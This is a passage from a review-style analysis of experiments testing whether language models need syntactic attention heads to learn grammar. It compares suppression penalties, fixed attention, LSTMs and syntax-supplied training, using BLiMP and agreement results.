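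The averages don't show which parts of grammar suffered. The paper breaks BLiMP scores down by phenomenon for normal training and for models that had the penalty for a limited time, but not for the model that had it throughout. Losing subject-verb agreement completely would lower the average by only about 0.045, and the drop at 100,000 steps was 0.07. Unless some scores fell below chance, the penalty must have affected other phenomena too.

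Chen and colleagues concede that the model "eventually discovers alternative ways to represent some of" the abilities that depend on SAS, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that SAS is necessary. But the average BLiMP score gives this concession little support, because it did not move closer to normal with more training. Particular phenomena may have recovered while others got worse.

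Promoting syntactic attention did not clearly improve grammar. The promoted model matched the normal one at 100,000 steps, and its lead of 0.02 at 300,000 steps is well within the error. In the promoted runs, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before UAS had levelled off, so Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention only has to reach a certain threshold. A threshold would also fit the lack of correlation between UAS and BLiMP across the 25 MultiBERTs, since all of them could be above it.

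### Is the loss of grammar just general damage?

Any strong penalty can make a model worse, and a worse model may do badly on grammatical tests whether or not it has syntactic heads. The promoted model is evidence against this explanation, because it had the highest loss and the lowest GLUE score of the four models but a normal BLiMP score. However, its training rewarded attention that may help with grammar, and that benefit could have offset the general damage.

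The models can be matched more closely by comparing them at different points in training. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed model had almost the same loss as the normal model after 100,000 steps (1.76 and 1.77) and almost the same GLUE score (0.73 and 0.74), but its BLiMP score was 0.62, compared with 0.74. It was about as good at filling in missing words but much worse at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The BLiMP difference is a little over two standard errors, so it would be good to see it replicated. But it makes general damage unlikely to explain the whole effect, and Chen and colleagues don't mention this difference.

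A harder problem is that the penalty also affects heads that don't specialise in syntax. In spaCy's scheme for English, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has eight links, and five connect neighbouring words: "The keys", "keys to", "the cabinet", "are on" and "the table". A head that always attended to the next word would incur the penalty on all five, even though it ignores syntax.

In normal BERT, the words closest to a position received most of the attention, but under suppression they no longer did. The pruning studies found that heads attending to the previous or next word are among the most useful in a transformer, so losing them could by itself harm grammar. For example, to prefer "these keys" to "these key", a model has to compare two neighbouring words, and the penalty discourages attention between them. The suppressed model may therefore have scored badly because it had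 trouble getting information from neighbouring words, rather than because it lacked a head specialised in determiners.

A second penalty could separate these explanations if it applied to equally many word pairs at the same distances but without a dependency link, such as "cabinet are" or "to the". If BLiMP accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be the loss of local attention. If it fell much less, the dependency links themselves would matter. Chen and colleagues don't report such a control.

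"Sudden Drops in the Loss" discusses the possibility that its penalty changed some other factor entangled with syntactic attention structure (SAS). One reply it gives is that the penalty specifically targets syntax, so the cause should lie in the model's internal syntactic representations, even if these are only closely associated with SAS. This reply falls back from a claim about specialised heads to one about syntactic information in general. The five neighbouring pairs in the example also show that the penalty targets more than syntax.

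Their other reply is that when they delayed the structure onset by applying the penalty for different lengths of time, the capabilities onset moved with it and always came after it. This is better evidence than the order of events in normal training, because the experimenters controlled the delay. But lifting the penalty also lets the model attend freely to nearby words again. If grammar depended on local attention in general, the capabilities onset would move in the same way.

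### A competing strategy

The suppressed model's loss began to fall sharply around step 6,000, long before the normal model's steep drop, and was briefly lower than that of both the normal and the promoted model. Chen and colleagues infer that suppression let the model learn an alternative strategy sooner, and that SAS competes with this strategy in normal training.

They think the alternative relies on the general content of a longer stretch of text instead of local syntax. To test this, they took segments of different lengths from 1,000 documents, hid one token in each and measured how well the model predicted it. The suppressed model improved first on the longest segments and then on progressively shorter ones. The normal model seemed to improve on all lengths at once at the structure onset, but its checkpoints were further apart at that stage, which could hide a similar sequence.

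The evidence from attention is less clear. Chen and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many words and low when it concentrates on a few. They argue that the suppressed model still focused on a few words, just not the nearest ones. That would require low entropy. The paper's text says the suppressed model's entropy was higher than normal, but the plot's caption says it was lower.

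The penalty may also cause the shift to distant words directly, because it raises the training loss when the model attends to neighbours. The shift therefore doesn't show that syntactic heads suppress attention to distant words in a model trained without the penalty.

Brief suppression is a better test of whether early syntactic heads keep the model from learning something useful. If they do, delaying them should produce a better model. Suppressing them for the first 3,000 steps led to an earlier and larger jump in UAS afterwards, and to a loss of 1.75 at 100,000 steps instead of 1.77. Chen and colleagues report this small difference as significant, but they chose 3,000 steps from several lengths because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, so selection probably explains part of the advantage. BLiMP and GLUE scores were not significantly better.

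By 300,000 steps, both models had a loss of 1.55, and none of the differences in quality was significant. So brief suppression speeds up learning temporarily at most. This is consistent with some competition early in training, but normal training evidently overcomes it.

### Lifting the penalty too late

Chen and colleagues also lifted the penalty at later points, up to step 50,000. The longer they waited, the later and smaller the jump in UAS became, until there was no clear jump. They conclude that a model can't make the normal transition to SAS after it has made the transition to the alternative strategy.

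Models released from the penalty in the middle of the alternative transition, at around 6,000 steps, ended up worse on the loss, GLUE and BLiMP than models released earlier or later. Within BLiMP, they had the lowest accuracy on every phenomenon except ellipsis. The pattern was the same when the researchers tested each model 50,000 steps after release, so differences in recovery time don't explain it. They suggest that a network is unusually sensitive to a change of objective while it is reorganising, and that a misstep then may do lasting harm.

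The models released from suppression after the alternative transition provide more evidence about necessity. They could form syntactic heads but never had the usual jump in UAS. If grammar required that jump, they should have done about as badly as the model suppressed throughout. Chen and colleagues instead describe the damage to these models as limited, although elsewhere they call the increase in loss significant.

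This result is hard to assess because the paper plots the scores without giving exact values. UAS may also have risen gradually in these models rather than abruptly. Still, the models released from suppression at 6,000 steps did worse on BLiMP than those released later, despite being suppressed for less time. Grammatical ability therefore can't depend only on how long a model went without syntactic heads.

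### The same penalty in left-to-right models

Aoyama and Wilcox applied a similar penalty to GPT-2 models with two layers and eight heads, trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text. They were mainly interested in how well the models fit human reading times, and used BLiMP mainly to check that the suppression had worked. They compared a normal model with one trained at λ = 0.001 and one at λ = 0.01.

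Under the weaker penalty, UAS rose briefly and then fell to almost zero by the end of training. Under the stronger penalty, it hardly rose. The brief rise suggests that ordinary language modelling pushes a network toward syntactic attention even when that attention is penalized.

From the point where the heads would normally form, the normal model scored highest on BLiMP, the weakly suppressed model came second and the strongly suppressed model came last. Aoyama and Wilcox call this a perfect correlation between penalty strength and score, but it is a ranking of only three models, which would fall into this order one time in six if the penalty had no effect. They don't mention repeating these runs from other random starting points. They also plot the BLiMP curves without printing scores, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the margin over chance the suppressed models kept.

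The ranking also makes it harder to attribute the whole loss to the absence of syntactic heads. Both suppressed models ended training with a UAS near zero, so if only that absence mattered, their BLiMP scores should have been close. Yet the strongly suppressed model scored lower. The stronger penalty may have done additional damage, or the weakly suppressed model may have kept something useful from its brief period with syntactic attention. The weakly suppressed model may also still have used information from syntactic neighbours through attention weights too small to affect UAS.

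A UAS near zero suggests that the penalty removed too much. A head that attended mainly to the previous word would match a fair share of dependency links without tracking syntax. If even the best heads matched almost no links, the models had probably lost ordinary attention to neighbouring words as well as specialised heads. Either loss could explain their lower BLiMP scores.

The penalty can also fail to suppress the attention that would most directly support agreement. A left-to-right model predicts the verb at the position of the word before it, and if that word has no dependency link to the subject, the penalty doesn't restrict attention between them. The penalty could still harm agreement indirectly, for instance by making it harder to work out which noun is the subject.

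Aoyama and Wilcox don't report the suppressed models' loss, so the comparison that helped with BERT isn't possible here. They found that syntactic suppression tended to improve the fit to human reading times. This doesn't rule out general damage, because the normal models' fit got worse as their predictions got better. A penalty that only kept a model's predictions from improving could therefore also improve the fit.

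The order of events in their normal models is also mixed evidence. In Pythia, as in BERT, BLiMP accuracy rose sharply immediately after UAS jumped. In the small GPT-2 models, BLiMP accuracy began climbing steeply at about 4 million tokens, paused between 32 and 64 million, when the syntactic heads formed, and then climbed again. The second rise could depend on the heads, but the first happened before they formed.

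A non-exhaustive search up to late 2026 found no other study that used this penalty and measured grammar. The published evidence on whether models need heads that track syntactic dependencies to learn grammar therefore consists of one experiment on BERT, with three runs per condition, and one on very small GPT-2 models. Neither experiment used a model as large as those in general use.

### Training-time tests of other structures

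Researchers have intervened in training to test other interpretable structures, with mixed results. One such structure is the class-selective neuron, which responds mainly to one category of image. According to Chen and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) controlled how selective neurons became during training and found that selectivity was often harmful. A structure that is easy for people to interpret can therefore harm the network.

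In a follow-up study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) showed that selectivity in the early and middle layers rises sharply during the first few passes through the data and then subsides. Removing selective neurons did much more harm in that early phase than later. The researchers conclude that the selective neurons that remain are left over from a stage when they were useful. Syntactic heads could likewise be useful early in training and matter less later.

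The best-studied case in language models is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head raises the probability of "Dursley". Induction heads form suddenly, at about the same time as models become much better at using earlier context (in-context learning).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing an induction head from a finished model can't show that the head's formation caused the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models, which normally can't form them, then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads can produce in-context learning, but it doesn't show that they are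 necessary for it, because the experiment never prevented them from forming.

For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model and left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the total, so the model gained nothing from copying. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads scored high for induction, compared with one in the altered model, and the altered model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower.

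The altered model could still learn new tasks from examples when it couldn't copy the answer from them, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs. On 34 tasks of this kind, it averaged 19.5%, and the normal model averaged 20.6%. When none of the examples happened to contain the right answer, it did better than the normal model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. These abilities also appeared at about the usual time in training. This part of in-context learning therefore developed without the sudden formation of many induction heads, which had looked like a precondition for in-context learning in general.

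Şahin and colleagues contrast their result with that of Chen and colleagues, which they describe as a case where a later ability did depend on an earlier structure. The methods also differ. Chen and colleagues changed what the model gains from a skill, while Şahin and colleagues directly restricted where its heads may attend. Şahin and colleagues also trained a control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the altered model. Ignoring a third of the tokens therefore did not by itself weaken copying. The syntactic experiments lack an equivalent control.

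Another approach is to give a model the attention patterns before it has learned them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia models just before and just after they acquired an ability such as repeating a sequence or completing a pattern. The researchers copied the attention weights of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement. Apparently, the rest of the network was almost ready, and the model was held back mainly because it had not learned where to attend.

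Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested, which makes a positive result more likely, and they didn't test grammar. Their method would be well suited to studying BERT's two onsets. An experimenter could copy the attention weights from just after the structure onset into a checkpoint from just before it and measure BLiMP accuracy. If accuracy rose at once, the earlier checkpoint lacked only those attention patterns. The delay between the two onsets in normal training suggests that accuracy might not rise at once, and that the model must first learn to use the heads' output.

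## Can a model be grammatical without learned syntactic heads?

A translation model in which no attention head learns where to attend can still distinguish correct from incorrect German verb forms more than 80% of the time. The penalties in the previous section discouraged syntactic attention but still allowed it. Some designs rule it out by fixing the attention weights before training or by replacing attention altogether. Others supply the syntax, so the model doesn't have to discover it.

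### Fixed attention in translation

A head that always attends to the same relative position can at best equal the positional baseline, so by definition it can't be a syntactic head. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. Some of these heads attend only to the current, previous or next token. Others spread their attention over a longer stretch. One of them covers all words at least two places back and gives word j, counting from zero, the weight

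(j + 1)³ / Σₖ (k + 1)³

For "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are", this fixed pattern assigns attention weights of 0.01 to "The", 0.08 to "keys", 0.27 to "to" and 0.64 to the second "the". The weights would be the same for the sixth word of any other sentence. The eighth head, the feed-forward layers and the whole decoder could still learn.

The model scored 24.63 BLEU on English-to-German translation, compared with 25.02 for a normal transformer. Fixing the eighth head as well gave 24.64. When there were only 133,000 training sentences, fixed patterns raised Vietnamese-to-English BLEU by 3 points.

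Raganato and colleagues also tested agreement, using pairs of German translations in which one version has the wrong verb form. With six decoder layers, they found no difference between the normal model and the model with seven fixed heads, however far the subject was from the verb. Switching off the one learned encoder head at test time made no difference either. Because the decoder could still learn to attend from a German verb to its subject, the result shows only that the encoder doesn't need syntactic heads for German agreement. They report no agreement scores for the version with all eight heads fixed.

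*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) removed that option by fixing the decoder's self-attention too. Each head's attention followed a bell curve centred on the previous, current or next word, with a weight of 0.40 at the centre, 0.24 one place away and 0.054 two places away. The value matrices, the feed-forward layers and the attention from decoder to encoder were still learnable. A further version also fixed the attention from decoder to encoder, so that each German word attended to roughly the corresponding position in the English sentence.

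The table shows results for English-to-German translation. The last three rows give the percentage of pairs in which the model ranked the correct translation higher, so guessing would score 50.

| Test | Normal | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 87.5 | 85.8 | 82.5 |
| Agreement within noun phrases | 54.2 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
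| Missing "nicht" ("not") | 94.0 | 91.4 | 83.2 |

On subject-verb agreement, the model with all attention fixed scored 32.5 points above chance, 87% of the normal model's 37.5. It lost about twice as many points on missing negation as on agreement, so the damage wasn't specific to syntax. The noun-phrase test is uninformative because even the normal model scored barely above chance.

Fixed attention can still carry a subject's number over some distance, in steps from one layer to the next. If every layer has a head centred one place back, the combined weights after n layers peak n places back, at about 0.40/√n. "Keys" is three places before "cabinet", so its weight from that position is only 0.054 after one layer but about 0.23 after three. This calculation ignores everything else the layers do.

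The fixed attention weights would be the same if "keys" were not the subject, so other parts of the network have to identify which noun is the subject. The feed-forward layers may do some of this. On English-to-Romanian translation, removing them lowered the BLEU score by 3.2 points in the model with fixed self-attention and by 1.8 points in the normal model.

This result comes the closest so far to showing that a transformer can be grammatical without syntactic heads, but it isn't a clear counterexample. The models with fixed attention fell further behind those with learned attention as the distance between subject and verb grew. You et al. also don't report results for sentences with attractors, which would show whether the models simply agreed with the nearest noun.

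### A Fourier transform in place of attention

Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *FNet*, replaced all the attention in a BERT-like model with a Fourier transform, a standard mathematical operation with nothing to learn. In a text of N tokens, position k receives

Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πi·nk/N)

where xₙ is the vector at position n. Every token contributes to every position, in proportions that depend only on where the tokens are. The model applies the same operation along the dimensions of each vector and keeps the real part of the result. Only the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the output layers learn.

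FNet averaged 76.7 on GLUE, compared with 83.3 for BERT. GLUE's only test of grammar was the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, where FNet got 69% right and BERT 73%. A model with no exchange between positions got 67%. That model judges each sentence without access to the words in it, so it presumably gives the more common answer every time. FNet's 69% is therefore very weak evidence of grammatical ability.

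The order reversed for the larger models, where FNet scored 78% and BERT 71%. Lee-Thorp and colleagues reported the best of several runs, and the larger BERT scored below the smaller one, so the test seems too noisy to settle the matter. They didn't use BLiMP or an agreement test.

A milder restriction may even help with grammar. Bu, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Static and Linear*, 2026) trained small left-to-right transformers with a forgetting gate, which gives each word a learned number between 0 and 1 that weakens attention to everything before it. Three gates apply between "cabinet" and "keys", so if each is 0.5, the weight on "keys" before normalisation falls to an eighth of what it would otherwise be.

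Bu and colleagues began with the full restriction and gradually relaxed it. From the fourth of ten epochs onward, their model scored higher on BLiMP than any model whose attention mechanism stayed the same throughout training, including the ordinary transformer. They tested those other models only after the last epoch, so some may have done better earlier. Unlike fixed attention, the gate lets the model form syntactic heads. The result therefore suggests that limiting attention early in training needn't harm grammar, but it doesn't show what happens without such heads.

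### Networks without attention

The older networks that Linzen and colleagues studied have no attention heads. These long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, read a sentence one word at a time and update a summary of fixed size. An LSTM trained specifically to predict whether a verb is singular or plural made errors in fewer than 1% of ordinary sentences, though it made more when attractors (nouns that differ in number from the subject) came between the subject and the verb.

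Warstadt and colleagues tested an LSTM language model and Transformer-XL on BLiMP. Both were trained on roughly 100 million words of Wikipedia, and both scored just under 70%. With that much text, an LSTM, which has no attention heads, could learn about as much of the grammar in BLiMP as a transformer could.

Comparisons like this need models that process text in the same direction. In a statistical analysis of 134 published BLiMP averages, Graichen and colleagues found that left-to-right models scored about 9 points lower than models that use context on both sides of a word, after adjusting for the amount of training text. A difference in scores between an LSTM and BERT could therefore be due to reading direction rather than attention.

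Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements*, made a closer comparison for BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as much text as a child encounters. They replaced the attention in a left-to-right transformer with mLSTM, a recent descendant of the LSTM. The transformer has 250 million parameters and the mLSTM model has 270 million. The table gives the range of BLiMP scores, in percent, over three learning rates.

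| Training text | Transformer | mLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 64.5–65.4 | 63.1–66.9 |
| 100 million words | 72.4–72.8 | 73.4–74.6 |

The mLSTM did at least as well as the transformer. Its lead with more text is small considering that three further mLSTM runs with identical settings differed by up to 2.2 points.

However, mLSTM is less different from attention than its name suggests. It stores information in a matrix C, which it updates at each word t:

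Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here vₜ and kₜ are a value and a key, as in attention, and the gates fₜ and iₜ control how much the network forgets and stores. To read from the matrix, the network multiplies it by a query qₜ. Writing out all the updates shows what an earlier word s contributes at word t, before a final rescaling:

(fₛ₊₁ · … · fₜ) · iₛ · (kₛ · qₜ) · vₛ

The network still compares the query at one word with the key of each earlier word, as an attention head does, but without the softmax. Part of an mLSTM could therefore learn to link the position before a verb to the verb's subject. Haller and colleagues didn't look for such links. Their result shows that a model can be grammatical without standard attention, but it may still need learned matching between words. State-space models such as Mamba, another recent alternative to attention, raise the same problem because their updates can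 be rewritten in a similar form.

The classic LSTM is better evidence that grammar in general doesn't require syntactic heads, because it has no mechanism for looking up earlier words. But it doesn't show that an ordinary transformer could learn grammar without them. An LSTM is built to pass a summary of the earlier words from each word to the next. A transformer without syntactic heads would need another way of using attention to carry that information forward, and it might not learn one in training.

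### Supplying the syntax

Testing whether a model improves when given syntactic structure can't establish that the model needs it, because a model that was already learning agreement in some other way could still benefit from information about where the subject is.

In *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* (2018), Strubell and colleagues directly trained one attention head to attend from each word to its syntactic parent. They tested how well the model identified who did what to whom, but didn't test whether it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding attention between syntactically linked words in BERT didn't clearly raise its scores on BLiMP, which does test this preference.

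StructFormer guides attention without annotated sentences. A small additional network predicts which words depend on which, and its predictions influence the attention weights. For the 2023 BabyLM challenge, Momen, Arps and Kallmeyer trained masked models of this kind on 10 million words (*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models*, 2023). They placed the additional network before or between the attention layers. The table shows some of the BLiMP results, in percent.

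| Phenomenon | Ordinary transformer | Network before attention | Network between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 64 | 70 | 60 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 63 | 70 | 63 |
| Irregular verb forms | 76 | 90 | 86 |
| Ellipsis | 79 | 79 | 72 |
| Average of BLiMP's 12 groups | 69.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |

The average rose by 3 points in one design and fell by 2.5 in the other. The largest gain was on irregular verb forms, which depend more on vocabulary than on links between words. The additional network also gives the model more parameters, and Momen and colleagues note that this may have affected the results.

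### Training on sentences and their trees

Larger gains have come from training models on phrase-structure trees, which group words into nested phrases instead of linking them in pairs. In *Transformer Grammars* (2022), Sartran, Barrett and colleagues added markers to the training text that open and close each phrase, so a model has to predict both markers and words. When "The keys to the cabinet" closes, a Transformer Grammar combines its parts into one vector. Later positions can attend to that vector but not to the words inside the phrase. No head can therefore attend from a following "are" to "keys", although the model still has access to the subject through the phrase's vector.

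Sartran and colleagues compared this design with two ordinary transformers of the same size, one trained on words alone and one on words with markers. They trained 100 copies of each on about 40 million words. The syntax score is the average percentage on 31 sets of constructed sentences. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Syntax score | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, documents |
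|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 69.5 | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Words and markers, ordinary attention | 80.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
| Transformer Grammar | 82.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |

Adding markers to the text accounts for 10.7 of the 13 points gained, and restricting attention accounts for the other 2.3. The restriction also makes the model considerably worse at predicting whole documents, partly because it has trouble repeating words from earlier sentences. An earlier model by Qian and colleagues (2021), with two heads specialised for syntax, scored 74.8 under somewhat different conditions.

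The gain depends on correct trees, and extra markers alone don't explain it. When Sartran and colleagues trained the models on systematically distorted trees, the syntax score fell to between 52 and 64, below that of the model trained on words alone. An LSTM-based model that also builds phrases scored 81.4, so the benefit of explicit syntax doesn't depend on attention heads.

### Does the benefit last in larger models?

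In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with models of up to 1 billion parameters. Because markers lengthen the text and so give the model more computation per word, the researchers also trained control models with one or two meaningless pause tokens after each token of text. The table gives BLiMP scores in percent.

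| Training sequence | 100M parameters | 500M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70.8 | 72.3 | 79.7 |
| Text and one pause | 70.9 | 70.9 | 80.8 |
| Text and two pauses | 72.6 | 72.7 | 80.4 |
| Text and phrase markers | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| Same, closing markers doubled | 81.5 | 83.7 | 81.0 |

In the model with 500 million parameters, phrase markers raised the score by over 10 points, while pauses made little difference. In the model with 1 billion, phrase markers raised the score by about 2 points over text alone and 1 point over the better pause model. The smaller gain may be due to the training text rather than model size, because the text also changed, from 0.8 billion tokens of BBC news to about 100 billion tokens from educational web pages.

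The scoring method may also favour the models with markers. Wang, Tu and colleagues estimate a sentence's probability by adding up its joint probability with each of up to 300 trees proposed by a parser. If the proposed trees fit ungrammatical sentences less well, the sum will underestimate the probabilities of those sentences more, which would raise the BLiMP score. The text-only and pause models need no such estimate.

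On a separate agreement test, phrase markers raised the accuracy of the 500-million-parameter models from 65% to 75%. In the 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy fell from 88% to 86% with markers and to 81% with doubled closing markers. All the agreement scores are multiples of 1/57, so the test probably has 57 items. If so, the larger model with markers got only one more item wrong than the text-only model, and the one with doubled closing markers got four more wrong.

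Supplying syntax also requires a parser for both training and testing, and the parser's errors can carry over into the model. The markers make the BBC text about 2.5 times as long, or 3.2 times with doubled closing markers.

The 1-billion-parameter model trained on text alone came within about 2 points of the best marker model on BLiMP, so it evidently didn't need to be given the syntax. It may have formed its own syntactic heads, which would make the markers largely redundant, or it may have learned the grammar in another way. Wang, Tu and colleagues didn't compare its attention with dependency links or remove any heads, so their scores fit either explanation.
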